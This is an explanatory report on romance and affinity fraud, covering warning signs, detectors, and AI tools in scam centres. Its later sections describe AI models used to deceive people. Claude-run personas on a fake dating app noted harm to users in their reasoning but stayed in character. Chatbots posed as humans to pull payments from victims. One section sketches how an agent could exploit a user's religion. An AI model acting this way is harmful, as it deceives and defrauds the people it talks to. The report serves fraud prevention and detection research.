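Carter's extracts cover one fraud from its early messages to its last threats. A man calling himself Dan began writing to Peggy when she had been on the dating site for three days. He said he had joined about a week earlier, complained about the "weirdos" there, and warned her about people who ask for money. Peggy already knew about them from another site, where a man had wanted £10,000 for a hospital operation and she had identified five of her contacts as scammers.

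Dan told a story about catching his fiancée with a close friend three weeks before their wedding, which gave him an excuse to ask for proof of trust later. He suggested that he and Peggy had both become fairly wealthy through hard work. She replied that she wasn't sure about wealth and had always lived within her means. She also said that when she committed to someone, it was for life.

Dan adapted his argument to Peggy's answer. He praised people who value a simple life, and said that anything beyond basic needs leads to vanity and that he would give up everything money can buy for what it can't. Peggy's modest way of living might have protected her from a get-rich-quick scheme, but Dan used it to give her a reason to care less about keeping her money.

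Twenty-seven days later, he asked for money and she refused. He accused her of valuing material things more than love and threatened her. He had also pressed her for an intimate photograph, dismissing her objections until she sent one. Just over five weeks after that, he blamed her for the loss of a business order and threatened to show naked pictures of her to her friends or post them online. Carter's account implies that Peggy had sent some money by then, but less than he wanted. It doesn't give the amounts or the date of her last payment.

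### The comparison with coercive control

Carter compares this behaviour with coercive control, a pattern of domination within a close relationship that is a crime in England and Wales. Her earlier article, *Distort, Extort, Deceive and Exploit* (Carter, 2021), examined a fraud in which the fraudster made health-related demands for money and urged secrecy to protect the relationship. In both romance fraud and coercive control, the perpetrator isolates the victim, distorts their sense of what is happening and makes them feel responsible for the perpetrator's wellbeing.

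Dan's messages fit this description, as do those of fraudsters who respond to doubts by threatening suicide, or who treat a request for a video call as proof that the victim doesn't trust them. The victim then has to defend herself, which lets the fraudster avoid explaining his own behaviour. The comparison helps to explain how people can have doubts and still comply, and why a request for money may not feel like attempted theft.

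The comparison is limited because an abusive partner may share the victim's home, children and friends, while a romance fraudster usually depends on messages. A man called David, suspicious of a woman who asked him for £750, ended the relationship by blocking her number. Blocking offers less protection once a fraudster has intimate pictures or a home address, and some fraudsters in Carter's collection threatened to use both.

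### Repeat victimisation and recovery fraud

Discovering the fraud doesn't always end it. Victims told Whitty that they grieved for the partner as well as the money, and some were more upset about losing the relationship. Some fraudsters exploited this by confessing, then claiming that they had really fallen in love. One man had fallen for romance frauds more than 40 times, paying small amounts and moving on quickly. Whitty suggests that the near-win for him was the hope that the next person might be real.

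Whitty's papers give different impressions of how often victims are defrauded again. In the 2013 paper, most victims who had learned of the fraud from the police went back to it or fell for a new one. The 2015 paper reports only that a second wave sometimes followed. Criminals also sell one another lists of previous victims, so someone who has already paid may face more attempts.

In recovery fraud, criminals offer to get a victim's money back for a fee. Whitty describes a fraudster who posed as an African police officer, said he had arrested the culprit and asked for payment to release the stolen money. The offer appeals to victims who want justice or who had meant the savings for their family.

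OpenAI found a larger version, probably operating from Cambodia, and named it "False Witness". The criminals used ChatGPT to create material for at least six fake law firms, which they promoted through advertisements and social media. They also impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. On a copy of the centre's website, the button for filing a complaint led to a fake Telegram account.

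The supposed lawyers claimed to work under the supervision of the International Criminal Court and promised to charge nothing until they had recovered all the money. They then asked for consultation fees, deposits to activate an account and a 15% "service fee" before they would release the funds. They also produced fake bar membership cards, as well as confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from seeking help elsewhere. The criminals' own messages suggest that some victims lost thousands of dollars, although OpenAI could not verify this.

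## How affinity fraud uses the trust inside a group

Unlike a romance fraudster, who has to build trust from nothing, an affinity fraudster only needs access to the trust that already exists in a congregation, a regiment or an immigrant community.

The promoter either already belongs to the group or joins it, then wins over someone other members respect. *Twisting trust* (Nash, Bouchard and Malm, 2017) describes earlier research by Comet on a Ponzi scheme that targeted military officers for more than ten years. The fraudsters introduced themselves on behalf of mutual friends who had already invested. The military rank of the people the officers trusted also influenced the officers' decisions to invest.

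The promoter presents the investment as a way to do what the group considers good, such as building churches or helping fellow immigrants. Members then tell one another about it. Those who have received early payments are convincing because they are telling the truth about their own returns. Members who have doubts may raise them only privately, or not at all, out of loyalty. Going to the police could embarrass the group and mean accusing a friend. In a Ponzi scheme, it could also stop the payments that other members rely on.

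### The Baptist Foundation of Arizona

The Baptist Foundation of Arizona began in 1948 as a charity that raised and invested money for Southern Baptist causes, so its leaders did not need to infiltrate the group. William Crotts succeeded his father, a pastor, as president in the early 1980s. Phoenix New Times' *The Moneychangers*, based on a six-month investigation in the late 1990s, describes how the foundation changed under him.

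The foundation borrowed from church treasuries, churchgoers and the general public, and paid interest several percentage points higher than insured bank deposits did. In its brochure, it described itself as a ministry and told investors that their money "touches the lives of countless numbers". It gave about $1.3 million of its own money to Southern Baptist causes in half a century, but spent $16 million on salaries in 1996 alone. It also lent nearly $140 million to companies that one serving and two former directors controlled.

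People who lend money at a high interest rate would normally ask what protects them if the borrower can't repay. The foundation offered no guarantee and the loans had no federal insurance, so it relied on its reputation among Southern Baptists. Christianity Today's *Investor Fury* reports that many of its sales representatives were pastors or former pastors. Churches had also invested about $22 million (Christianity Today, 2001), which may have reassured their members.

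The foundation's board, where seven of the 21 directors were pastors, also relied on trust instead of checking. Several former directors told the newspaper that Crotts had hidden the insider loans from most of the board until 1996, when the auditors, Arthur Andersen, insisted on full disclosure. One recalled that the board "wasn't upset", because most directors assumed that Crotts had acted in the foundation's interest, but the board then ordered him to work with a committee on investments. Three former directors said that people who questioned unusual deals did not get another term.

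Few outsiders could check on the foundation, either. Southern Baptists value independence from central authority, and the state convention did little more than nominate the foundation's directors. As a religious body, the foundation didn't have to file the annual tax form that other foundations must make public.

Some of the evidence was available to anyone who read the accounts. The audited statement for 1996 showed that the foundation owed interest on $335 million but earned interest on only $173 million. However, the statement identified the insiders only by labels such as "Benefactor B".

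Four accountants and a lawyer at the foundation understood the problem and resigned in 1996. Phoenix New Times' *Poring a Foundation* quotes letters from three of them. Richard Polley, an accountant, told Crotts that the matter was at its core "a sin issue", so the values that attracted investors also gave employees a reason to object. But they complained to their managers first. Another accountant, Michael Maxson, wrote that lawyers were encouraging him to go to the authorities, and that he had hesitated because of the foundation's religious nature and what might happen to investors. He asked Crotts to come forward instead. By the end of 1997, the foundation's interest-bearing debts had grown to $382 million.

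After the newspaper published its findings and the state began to investigate, Crotts told investors that the paper was "quite anti-Christian", making the dispute about loyalty rather than the accounts.

The foundation filed for bankruptcy in November 1999. Christianity Today reports 13,000 investors, most of them elderly, while Baptist News Global's *Appeals court upholds convictions of Baptist Foundation of Arizona officials* (2009) reports more than 11,000. A jury convicted Crotts and the foundation's former lawyer, Thomas Grabinski, of fraud in 2006. The convictions support what the newspaper reported about the money, but its account of how the board treated dissent relies on former directors who refused to be named.

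### Who recruited whom in WinCapita

WinCapita was a Finnish Ponzi scheme that ran from 2003 to 2008 and claimed to make money from sports betting and later from currency trading. It grew to more than 10,000 members, about 0.2% of Finland's population. New members needed an invitation from an existing member who knew them personally. Friends, relatives, colleagues, neighbours and members of religious communities recruited one another, so WinCapita was not an affinity fraud on a single group. The case is useful because the police asked thousands of investors who had invited them.

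*How Do Investment Ideas Spread through Social Interaction?* (Rantala, 2016) used those interviews to map the network. Only a quarter of investors had recruited anyone. Half of those recruiters brought in one or two people, but one brought in 120. A few well-connected recruiters made the scheme spread much faster. Every investor in the mapped network was within 15 invitations of the founder, Hannu Kailajärvi. Rantala also simulated networks with the same share of recruiters and the same average number of recruits, but without the extremes. Those networks took an average of 161 steps to reach as many people.

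The most active recruiters were typically men with high incomes who met many people through their work or position, such as sales representatives, managers and people active in religious communities. Recruiters earned more than the person they invited in 61% of pairs, and were about a year older on average.

Most recruiters seem to have been sincere. The police concluded that only Kailajärvi knew the full truth. *Keeping Up with the Ponzis* (Rantala, 2017) found that recruiters also invested more of their own money than other members did, by an amount equal to 13–14% of their annual income. But they had a financial incentive to recruit, because WinCapita credited them with €200 for each recruit and 20% of that person's supposed profits. Recruits typically joined about seven months after the person who invited them. Members could withdraw money after six months, so many recruiters could already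 point to real payments, much like the early withdrawals in romance baiting.

People also invested more when their recruiter had a higher income, was older or had more education than they did. Rantala compared people who had the same recruiter, which removes differences in how persuasive each recruiter was overall. When the recruiter had a higher income, recruits tended to invest an extra 6–12% of their annual income. They may have found richer people more credible, or may have wanted to keep up with them. Rantala had no data on people who declined an invitation, and so could not tell whether richer members were better at persuading people or simply invited more of them.

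In September 2007, a television journalist suggested that WinCapita might be a Ponzi scheme. Many investors told the police that the report had strengthened their faith in the club. The authorities took no visible action afterwards, so investors concluded that the authorities must have looked into it and found nothing wrong. Some still refused to believe WinCapita was a fraud after the police showed them the evidence.

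The police files mention divorces, suicides and broken friendships after the collapse. *Household Responses to Phantom Riches* (Knüpfer, Rantala and colleagues, 2023) found that investors' income from work fell by 6%, which cost them more than twice as much in the long run as the investment. Their income began to fall when they joined, perhaps because people who expected to become rich worked less. The loss of trust can also affect people who never invested. *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2016) found that after Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme collapsed, communities with more exposure to his victims withdrew money from investment advisers and put more cash in banks.

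### When investors do check

Advisor Perspectives' *Lessons from a Ponzi Scheme* (2016) suggests that anyone who investigated WinCapita's corporate structure should have easily discovered the fraud, since the company consisted of a website and a shell company in Panama. Checking was less helpful to investors in Eron Mortgage, a Canadian firm that took $240 million from 2,285 people between 1993 and 1997. Nash's thesis *Trusting the Con Man* (2013) describes how Eron's owners and staff recruited some investors, independent brokers recruited others, and investors unknowingly drew their own friends and relatives into the fraud.

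Nash and colleagues surveyed Eron's investors and analysed the answers of 331 who had named at least one person who influenced them. About 47% named only friends, relatives or fellow investors, 19% named only Eron's own people, 15% named only brokers or regulators, and the rest named a mixture. Those who relied only on friends, relatives and fellow investors made fewer checks than those with a mixture of sources, which suggests that a friend's word partly replaced research.

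Yet investors who made more checks put in more money at the start and lost more in the end, relative to their income. This is probably because Eron had falsified much of what they were checking, so the checks may have made them feel safer. Just over half of the investors looked at photographs of the properties, and just over half read the prospectus, which were the two most common checks. Only 7% contacted the provincial securities commission.

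That doesn't mean checking is harmful, because the survey covered only people who invested and missed anyone who checked, became suspicious and walked away. Nash and colleagues discuss a study of an American oil and gas fraud by Baker and Faulkner, who found that investors who did their own research lost less. The oil and gas company had started as a legitimate business, whereas Eron was a fraud from the beginning.

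### What an affinity link adds

Case studies can't show whether affinity makes a fraud more successful, because people tend to write about spectacular frauds. *Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* (Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2015) analyzed 376 schemes that the SEC prosecuted between 1988 and 2012. SEC documents mentioned family or friends among the victims in 11% of cases, a shared religion in 10% and a shared ethnicity in 7%.

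Schemes with more of these links lasted longer. Each additional link was associated with a duration about 20% longer (a coefficient of 0.184 on the natural log of duration), or seven to eight more months for a typical scheme of about three years. Schemes that advertised through the mass media were about 40% shorter.

The paper's abstract also associates affinity links with larger sums and a larger share for the fraudster, but its main results don't support this. The estimated effect on the amount raised was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the effect on the fraudster's share was close to zero. Paying people to recruit investors was the only factor clearly associated with raising more money.

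The link with duration is a correlation. Schemes may last longer because group members trust the promoter for longer or keep complaints to themselves, but a longer scheme also has more time to reach the promoter's friends and fellow worshippers. The SEC may also have left out some affinity links, and its data exclude any schemes that groups kept from its attention.

With population and other factors held constant, states with more religious people tended to have fewer fraud schemes. Utah, where many people belong to the same church, had the highest rate of schemes per person of any state, though Washington, DC's was higher.

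*Mechanisms of affinity fraud victimization* (Dearden, Jasperson and Miller, 2024) reports a survey of 1,030 Americans. More religious people were more likely to choose an investor who shared an affinity with them. General trust in others had a weaker association with that choice, and belief in a just world had no association with it. These are correlations, and a choice in a survey is a much smaller commitment than handing over savings, but the results suggest that affinity fraud depends on more than general gullibility.

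### Borrowed trust

Deason et al. and Nash et al. both use the sociologist Lynne Zucker's distinction between two sources of trust, which helps explain how romance fraud and affinity fraud differ. People can trust someone because of past dealings with them, or because they share a characteristic such as religion or ethnicity. Romance fraudsters build up a history of dealings through months of messages. Affinity fraudsters rely on the shared characteristic and on members' past dealings with whoever recommends the scheme.

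Affinity fraudsters can also infer a target's values from group membership instead of learning them in conversation. The inference is crude, since two members of the same church may disagree about how much tradition or independence matters. But the fraudster can appeal to values the group publicly professes, which members may be reluctant to question in front of one another.

Romance fraudsters try to isolate their victims because a friend might see through the story. In an affinity fraud, the friend may have already invested, so asking for a second opinion offers little protection unless it comes from someone outside the group.

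### Agents that adopt a religious or political voice

A value-aware agent could use either approach, learning over months that a user feels a duty to her parents or inferring a whole set of values from one mention of her church or political party. The steps of affinity fraud suggest some signs a user might notice.

| Step | Possible sign in an agent |
|---|---|
| Belonging | It says "we" when talking about the user's church or party |
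| Respected endorser | It mentions that a pastor or campaigner the user admires has bought the product |
| Moral language | It describes a purchase as a religious duty or a way to support the cause |
| Word of mouth | It encourages the user to bring in friends from the same group |
| Containing complaints | It dismisses a critical news report or regulator as hostile to the group |

None of these signs proves manipulation, since a denomination may openly run its own assistant. The Arizona case suggests checking whether the religious language accompanies or replaces the facts an investor needs, such as fees, guarantees and who receives the money.

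An agent could also spread a fraud in good faith, like the sincere pastor. If an operator supplies false figures about a fund, the agent may repeat them to users who trust it after months of honest help. It could reach far more people than WinCapita's most active recruiter, but it would have no savings or friendships to lose.

Deason, Rantala, Nash, Dearden and their colleagues all studied human promoters and investors, so their results can't show whether people would trust software in the same way. Experiments on personalised AI messages partly address this by testing whether tailoring changes people's minds. A more direct test would have an agent recommend the same investment to some people in a neutral voice and to others in the voice of their own religion or party, then measure how many in each group checked the facts before accepting.

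## Which warning signs recur and how well they identify fraud

Official guidance and research on romance fraud describe much the same warning signs. A sign can protect someone only if it appears before the first payment and is rare in genuine relationships, and few signs meet both conditions.

### The recurring signs

The FTC describes a new acquaintance who soon wants to leave the dating platform, talks of true love but can't meet, then urgently asks for money and says exactly how to send it. A February 2026 FBI warning also lists trying to isolate people from friends and family, and promising to meet but always cancelling because of an emergency.

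Banks see a different sign when customers hide what a payment is for. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed 60 confirmed cases at six banks and payment firms for *Combating romance fraud* (2025). In 42% of cases the victim had misled the firm, often under the fraudster's influence, and one victim produced fabricated documents.

In *Love as Bait*, Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan (2025) used 50 empirical studies to write a "crime script", a step-by-step account of how offenders operate. The table below orders the signs in a similar way, although individual frauds vary.

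| Sign | When it usually appears | Before the first loss? | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid intimacy | First days or weeks | Yes | Some couples fall in love quickly |
| Move to a private channel | First days or weeks | Yes | Genuine couples also leave the dating app |
| Avoiding a meeting or other verification | Throughout | Yes | Distance, work, caution about strangers |
| Secrecy | During grooming | Usually | New couples often keep quiet |
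| Discouraging outside advice | During grooming, and when doubts arise | Usually | A dislike of gossip, a family quarrel |
| Request for money, or an investment tip | End of grooming | Only just | Partners do lend each other money |
| Urgency | With the request | Only just | Real emergencies |
| Insistence on a payment method that is hard to reverse | With the request | Only just | Few |
| Coaching on what to tell a bank | When a bank asks questions | Often not | Almost none |

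The most telling signs come late, after early ones that have plenty of innocent explanations. Fraudsters may not coach a victim until after the first loss, because they often start with small payments that look like normal spending. The FCA found that firms are less likely to flag later payments to a recipient they already regard as trusted. The victim may therefore have paid several times before anyone at the bank asks a question.

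Some frauds also lack the familiar signs. In some of the FCA's cases, the fraudster had met the victim in person. Workers in scam compounds told Gressel and colleagues that they used face-swapping software for short video calls, so seeing someone's face on a screen no longer proves that they are genuine. A willingness to talk about fraud doesn't prove it either. One scammer told a decoy run by Spokoyny and colleagues about people who try to steal gift cards, then asked whether the decoy had met any, much as Dan warned Peggy.

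### Why a common sign can be a weak one

Some guidance treats a single sign as proof of fraud. State of Connecticut's *Romance Scams* tells readers that anyone who receives a message such as "I'm on an oil rig or ship" is dealing with a scam, but a few people who work on oil rigs do use dating sites.

How much a sign reveals depends on how often it appears in frauds, how often it appears in genuine courtships, and how common fraud is to begin with. Bayes' theorem combines the three:

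P(fraud given the sign) = P(sign in frauds) × P(fraud) ÷ P(sign in all courtships)

To illustrate the calculation, suppose that 1 in 200 online courtships is fraudulent. One warning sign appears in 80% of frauds and 10% of genuine courtships, and a second appears in 70% of frauds and 2% of genuine courtships. Suppose also that the signs are independent within each group, so the presence of one doesn't change the probability of the other. In 10,000 courtships, the numbers would be as follows.

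| | Frauds | Genuine courtships | Chance of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| All courtships | 50 | 9,950 | 0.5% |
| First sign present | 40 | 995 | About 4% |
| Both signs present | 28 | About 20 | About 58% |

The first sign appears in most frauds, yet about 96% of the people who see it are in a genuine courtship. The second sign appears in fewer frauds but is much stronger evidence. A fraud is 35 times as likely as a genuine courtship to show it, a figure called the likelihood ratio. The first sign's likelihood ratio is only eight.

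In practice, warning signs are rarely independent. A genuine couple who live far apart may be both unable to meet and quick to move to a private app. If 10% of the genuine courtships with the first sign also had the second, instead of 2%, about 100 genuine courtships would show both signs alongside the 28 frauds, and the chance of fraud would be only 22%. A second sign therefore adds little evidence of fraud when it has the same innocent explanation as the first. Some firms in the FCA's review combined signs that are harder to explain together, such as spending on dating sites followed by a loan that the customer immediately sent on through a money transfer service.

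The chance of fraud also depends on the starting rate. If 1 in 10 courtships were fraudulent, perhaps because they all began with a message from a stranger, the first sign alone would raise the chance of fraud to 47%.

*Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues* suggests that few people reason in this way. It links poor lie detection to giving too little weight to statistical cues and too much to one's own behaviour.

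A weak warning sign can still justify a simple precaution. A 4% chance of fraud is a good reason to run a reverse image search on someone's photograph, but a poor reason to end the relationship. The FTC's main rule is never to send money or gifts to a sweetheart you haven't met, and people can follow it without estimating the chance of fraud. The rule would cause most genuine couples little inconvenience, and it would stop many frauds even if the victim had missed every earlier sign.

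### Gaps in the evidence

Researchers mostly study known frauds, so their data can show how often a sign appears in fraud but not how often it appears in genuine courtships. Without both rates, nobody can calculate the sign's likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly it indicates fraud. Agreement between official lists of warning signs doesn't supply the missing rate, because agencies that learn from victims' complaints will tend to hear about the same behaviour.

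The research on known frauds is narrow. Of the 26 studies in *What do we know about online romance fraud studies?*, 15 concerned victims, eight concerned offenders and three concerned the general public. Monica Whitty wrote or co-wrote nine of them. Two pairs of studies each shared a dataset, and another study analysed a single case. Almost all the data on victims came from rich countries, although three of the offender studies came from Ghana. The review included only work in English, so it may have missed research from elsewhere.

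Hindsight can also distort victims' accounts of warning signs. Someone who knows how the relationship ended may remember a cancelled visit as an obvious warning, even if it seemed like bad luck at the time. A similar effect appeared in a seven-day experiment by Gressel and colleagues, where 20 of 22 participants identified which of their two chat partners was an AI, but only after learning that one of them was.

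Evidence from people who escaped early would help show which warning signs work in practice, but few studies include them. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) used a nationally representative survey of 2,864 people to ask near victims why they hadn't fallen for a fraud, and victims how they could have prevented it. The survey covered 11 types of fraud, mostly online, and what protects someone from a fake web shop may not protect them from a romance scammer after two months of affectionate messages.

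The system built by Spokoyny and colleagues at the University of California San Diego provides a partial check on memory, because it recorded scammers' messages as they arrived. It supports what victims say about private channels. In 63.4% of conversations the scammer asked to move to another app, and typically did so early. (The paper gives the median as 11 messages in one place and 24 in another.)

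Appeals to urgency or scarcity appeared in only 6.7% of the recorded conversations, less often than the guidance would suggest, probably because most scammers had not reached the stage at which they would need to hurry anyone. Payment details and cryptocurrency addresses typically came up only after about 75 messages, and the average conversation ended well before that. A cryptocurrency address appeared in 2.9% of conversations and a Cash App account in 3.7%. Urgency may therefore still be common in completed frauds, but the recordings suggest that people shouldn't expect it as an early warning.

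The check was also limited because the system could converse only in English and the analysis left out conversations with fewer than ten turns. The decoys followed the researchers' instructions, so the recordings can't show how a real victim would have changed the conversation.

### Moderation tools and the romance-baiting test

Software could look for the signs on a person's behalf. Developers of AI products already use moderation tools to scan text for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested three of these tools, Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API, on 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days. Research ethics prevented them from sending real dialogues to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write the dialogues from a scammers' playbook. Human experts checked 40% of them.

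None of the three tools detected the fraud. They flagged 2.0%, 18.8% and 1.6% of the dialogues respectively, but always because of an innocent message. One tool classed an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. For other scams, Llama Guard flagged 97.6% of dialogues about fake tax demands and 75.6% of those about e-commerce scams, while the other two tools flagged none of either.

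The tools failed because they judged each message separately and the dialogues stopped before anyone tried to take money. Two of the tools look mainly for abusive language, which a romance fraudster avoids during grooming. A filter strict enough to flag a fraudster's friendly messages would also flag those of many genuine couples.

### Detectors that follow a whole conversation

*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a detector that keeps a running summary of the conversation. A language model writes the summary after three messages, then updates it every two to five, more often if the conversation looks suspicious. The detector compares who the sender claims to be with who they appear to be, and looks for signs such as secrecy, a change of channel or a request for money.

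The tests used LoveFraud02, a collection of 83 real romance fraud conversations with a median length of 469 messages, and a mixed collection of 128 scams of eight kinds and 150 harmless conversations. They also included two simpler methods that used the same language model.

| Method | Romance frauds found | Mixed scams found | False alarms in mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last six messages only | 48.2% | 60.9% | 0% |
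| Whole transcript at once | 97.6% | 96.9% | 1.3% |
| Running summary | 100% | 98.4% | 2.7% |

The comparison shows how much evidence lies outside any short stretch of conversation. The running summary also lets the detector warn early, at the sixth message in the median romance fraud. However, LoveFraud02 contains no harmless conversations, so a program that labelled every conversation a fraud would also have scored 100%.

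The false alarms therefore matter as much as the frauds found. The detector raised four in the mixed set, and according to the paper's error analysis, all four came from a group of just 15 harmless conversations that the researchers had written to resemble scams. In a further test on 76 such conversations, it raised five false alarms (6.6%), two of them on friendly exchanges that followed a wrong-number message. Adnan and colleagues call 6.6% a realistic upper bound for everyday use, but their confidence interval runs from 2.8% to 14.5% because the test included so few conversations.

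Scams made up 46% of the mixed set, which helps explain why 96.9% of the detector's alerts there were correct. If 1 in 200 courtships were fraudulent, as in the example above, only about 15% of alerts from an equally accurate detector would be correct. At a false-alarm rate of 6.6%, that share would fall to 7%.

Even these figures may overstate how well the detector performs. The further test included harmless messages from recruiters, banks and relatives, but no genuine online courtships. The harmless conversations in the mixed set had at most 32 turns, while a real couple might exchange thousands of messages, and each new check would be another chance for a false alarm.

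*Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) describes a chatbot for the messaging app LINE, intended to identify which stage a romance scam has reached and give advice suited to that stage.

*PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict that a scammer was about to reach the final stage, for instance by asking for payment. It used 11,573 scam conversations reconstructed from reports to the Better Business Bureau. With false alarms held at 10%, the methods gave between 1.3 and 2 turns' warning on average. A model that used only the turn number gave 1.76 turns, slightly more than the model that was best overall at recognising risky turns. Four general-purpose language models from 2024 and 2025, not trained on the task, were worse at recognising risky turns than the turn-number model.

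Two turns may be more useful than they sound, since one turn in a victim's report could represent days of conversation. But every conversation in the collection was a scam, and a false alarm in this test meant a warning that came too early. The 10% rate therefore doesn't measure how often the models would flag an honest partner.

*The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (Ma, Yanai and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector, trained on scam reports and customer-service conversations, that a bank could use when it questions a customer about a payment. The detector sorted 1,115 real conversations into six broad scam tactics with 84.4% accuracy, but that figure does not measure how well it distinguishes scams from genuine payments. The detector also relies on what customers tell the bank, and many romance fraud victims mislead their bank.

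### Signs that still apply to an openly artificial assistant

An agent posing as a human lover can show every sign in the list, but an openly artificial assistant also shows some of them without doing anything wrong. It can't meet anyone, its conversations are usually private from the start, and it may be warm from the first message. Gressel and colleagues point out that people want assistants to be empathetic and to remember things, qualities that fraudsters also use to create dependence. A sign that appears in nearly every honest conversation has a likelihood ratio close to one, so it barely helps the user identify fraud.

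Users still need to verify an assistant. They need to know who operates it, who earns money from its recommendations, and whether independent sources support its claims. These questions replace the question of whether the partner is a real person. Evasive answers are a weak reason for caution, because an honest assistant may lack information about its operator's business arrangements.

Requests for money are likely to take a different form, since an assistant has no sick child or missed flight. It could recommend a product, subscription or investment, and might mention a deadline. Ordinary shops also set deadlines, so urgency is a weaker sign of fraud here than in a courtship. Urgency is a stronger sign if the assistant also hides the operator's commission or insists on a payment that the user can't reverse.

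Secrecy and discouraging outside advice carry over better to assistants. An assistant might reasonably help someone plan a surprise party, or leave an abusive partner without telling them, but it has much less reason to ask a user to hide the assistant's own advice, or to say that a sister or an accountant wouldn't understand an investment. Helping a customer mislead a bank about a payment is probably the clearest sign, because the bank asks its questions to protect the customer, and someone following an honest recommendation should be able to answer them truthfully.

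## AI agents run by fraudsters

A fraudster who uses an AI agent usually wants it to pass for a person. Scam centres first used AI to translate and polish messages that workers sent. Some operations now let software hold the conversations, although people still do much of the work, especially taking the money.

### AI tools in scam centres

In an early case, OpenAI (2025) banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, apparently based in Cambodia, that scammers used to translate and write short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English for a romance-baiting scam. They often targeted American men in their forties who worked in medicine, and replied to the men's social media posts about golf.

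Gressel and colleagues asked about AI in 34 of their interviews, from late 2024 into 2025. All 34 insiders said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. At least three-quarters described using AI to translate and polish messages, draft replies and swap faces in short video calls. A worker could write to someone in Arabic or Italian without knowing the language, or ask for the tone of an upper-class professional. Fewer than 35% described more automated methods, such as generating many versions of a "wrong number" message or having one worker answer several targets at once with AI-written replies. Nobody reported an AI agent that did all the grooming or ran a whole fraud.

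In June 2026, the Associated Press (AP) and the documentary series FRONTLINE published an investigation of scam centres in Myanmar. The AP's report, carried by ABC News as *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, a trafficking victim from southern India who posed as Ella, a 28-year-old Singaporean. He had four days to make each target fall in love with her. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people across dozens of profiles, while supervisors carried electric batons. Records he smuggled out list about 50,000 targets from at least 17 countries in one month. That is more than 1,600 a day, so most probably received little more than an opening message.

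Koorimannil's software relied on AI models from American companies. The investigation described in DVB's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026) found that developers had built such tools mainly on ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The reporters used tens of thousands of leaked files and interviewed 58 victims and about three dozen current and former scammers. TRM Labs, which analyses cryptocurrency transactions, found that scammers who bought the tools took in tens of millions of dollars. This figure doesn't measure what AI contributed, since the scammers might have stolen much of that money without it.

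C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates security threats, examined the tools for the AP. Its report *Deceptive by Design* (2026) analyses the source code of some that its researchers downloaded. One product, KT Smart Translation, worked with 14 social media platforms and more than 100 languages. It also included a roleplay chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, to which users could add knowledge of a particular industry. C4ADS thinks this may have helped workers with little education play characters with highly technical jobs. Another set of tools, 007TG, let workers manage chats from many platforms in one place, send AI-generated replies and pass targets to one another.

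007TG also included a program for monitoring the workers. It took random screenshots of their computers, used AI to write reports on their behaviour, and tracked changes in the emotions that targets expressed. Managers probably used the emotional analysis to check whether workers were meeting their quotas. AI may therefore have made forced labour in these centres easier to control without replacing it.

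Source code shows what a tool can do, but not how often scammers use each feature. C4ADS also can't follow 007TG any further, because the company shut down in December 2025 and blamed hackers. OpenAI banned three accounts after the AP shared its findings, according to The Journal's *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*.

Gressel and colleagues expect raids on scam compounds to push syndicates towards full automation, because software doesn't need a building full of workers. So far, syndicates in Myanmar seem to have responded by moving. Satellite images show at least 25 new compounds deep inside the country since a crackdown along the Thai border in autumn 2025.

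### "Date Bait"

AI played a larger part in "Date Bait", a fake dating service that OpenAI found targeting Indonesian men. OpenAI divides scams into three stages, the ping (contact), the zing (emotion) and the sting (payment), which help show where work passed between software and people.

For the ping, or first contact, the scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for an upmarket dating and escort service. They aimed the ads at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. Men who clicked reached an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked what type of woman and relationship they wanted and then directed them to Telegram.

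In the "zing" stage, the scam combined automated chat with human operators who used ChatGPT. The "receptionist's" messages became more romantic and sexual, and then a "mentor" took over. Mentors used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the target to pay for a series of "missions".

In the sting, the scammers invented final charges, then blocked victims who had paid as much as they could. The scammers also used ChatGPT to produce daily administrative reports that listed each target, the staff responsible and the amount they hoped to take at the end.

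OpenAI thinks the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. Judging by their messages, the scammers may have made thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI couldn't verify this. It also cautions against attributing too much of the operation's success to AI, because the targeted advertisements seem to have attracted many of the victims.

The scammers' records were mostly about money. An interest in yachts suggests wealth, and the daily reports estimated what each man could still pay. The monitoring software in 007TG tracked emotion, which may indicate how close someone is to paying. Neither the records nor the software profiled a person's values, although the chats would often have contained the material for such a profile.

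### The fake dating apps

An operation used more than 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) labels it GTG-15001, where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", the company's term for people it has observed abusing AI. CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 versions of its dating app for users in the United States. Three in four profiles were AI, and the studio hired real people mainly for video calls.

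Koorimannil's shifts suggest how much labour this could save. If every worker kept up 100 conversations, it would take 250 workers to stay in touch with 25,000 people. But the number of conversations doesn't show how many users paid, or whether a person would have persuaded more of them to pay.

Because the studio ran the app, it had no independent moderators to avoid and no need to move users to a private channel, unlike a scammer on a genuine dating site. A request to switch channels, one of the most common early warning signs, might therefore never appear. A video call with a real person could reassure even a user who knew about face-swapping software.

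In some ways the studio resembled an ordinary company that profits when people spend time on its app. The difference is that it deceived its users by advertising a service with human members and filling most of the profiles with software.

The personas ran on Anthropic's model Claude, which writes out reasoning before some of its replies. The reasoning sometimes mentioned harm to the user, but the replies stayed in persona.

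### The seven-day experiment

Gressel and colleagues tested whether people would trust an AI persona as much as a human one. They recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and related networks. Four took part only in a pilot, and ten of the remaining 32 withdrew, which left 22 people from 12 countries. Most had a degree.

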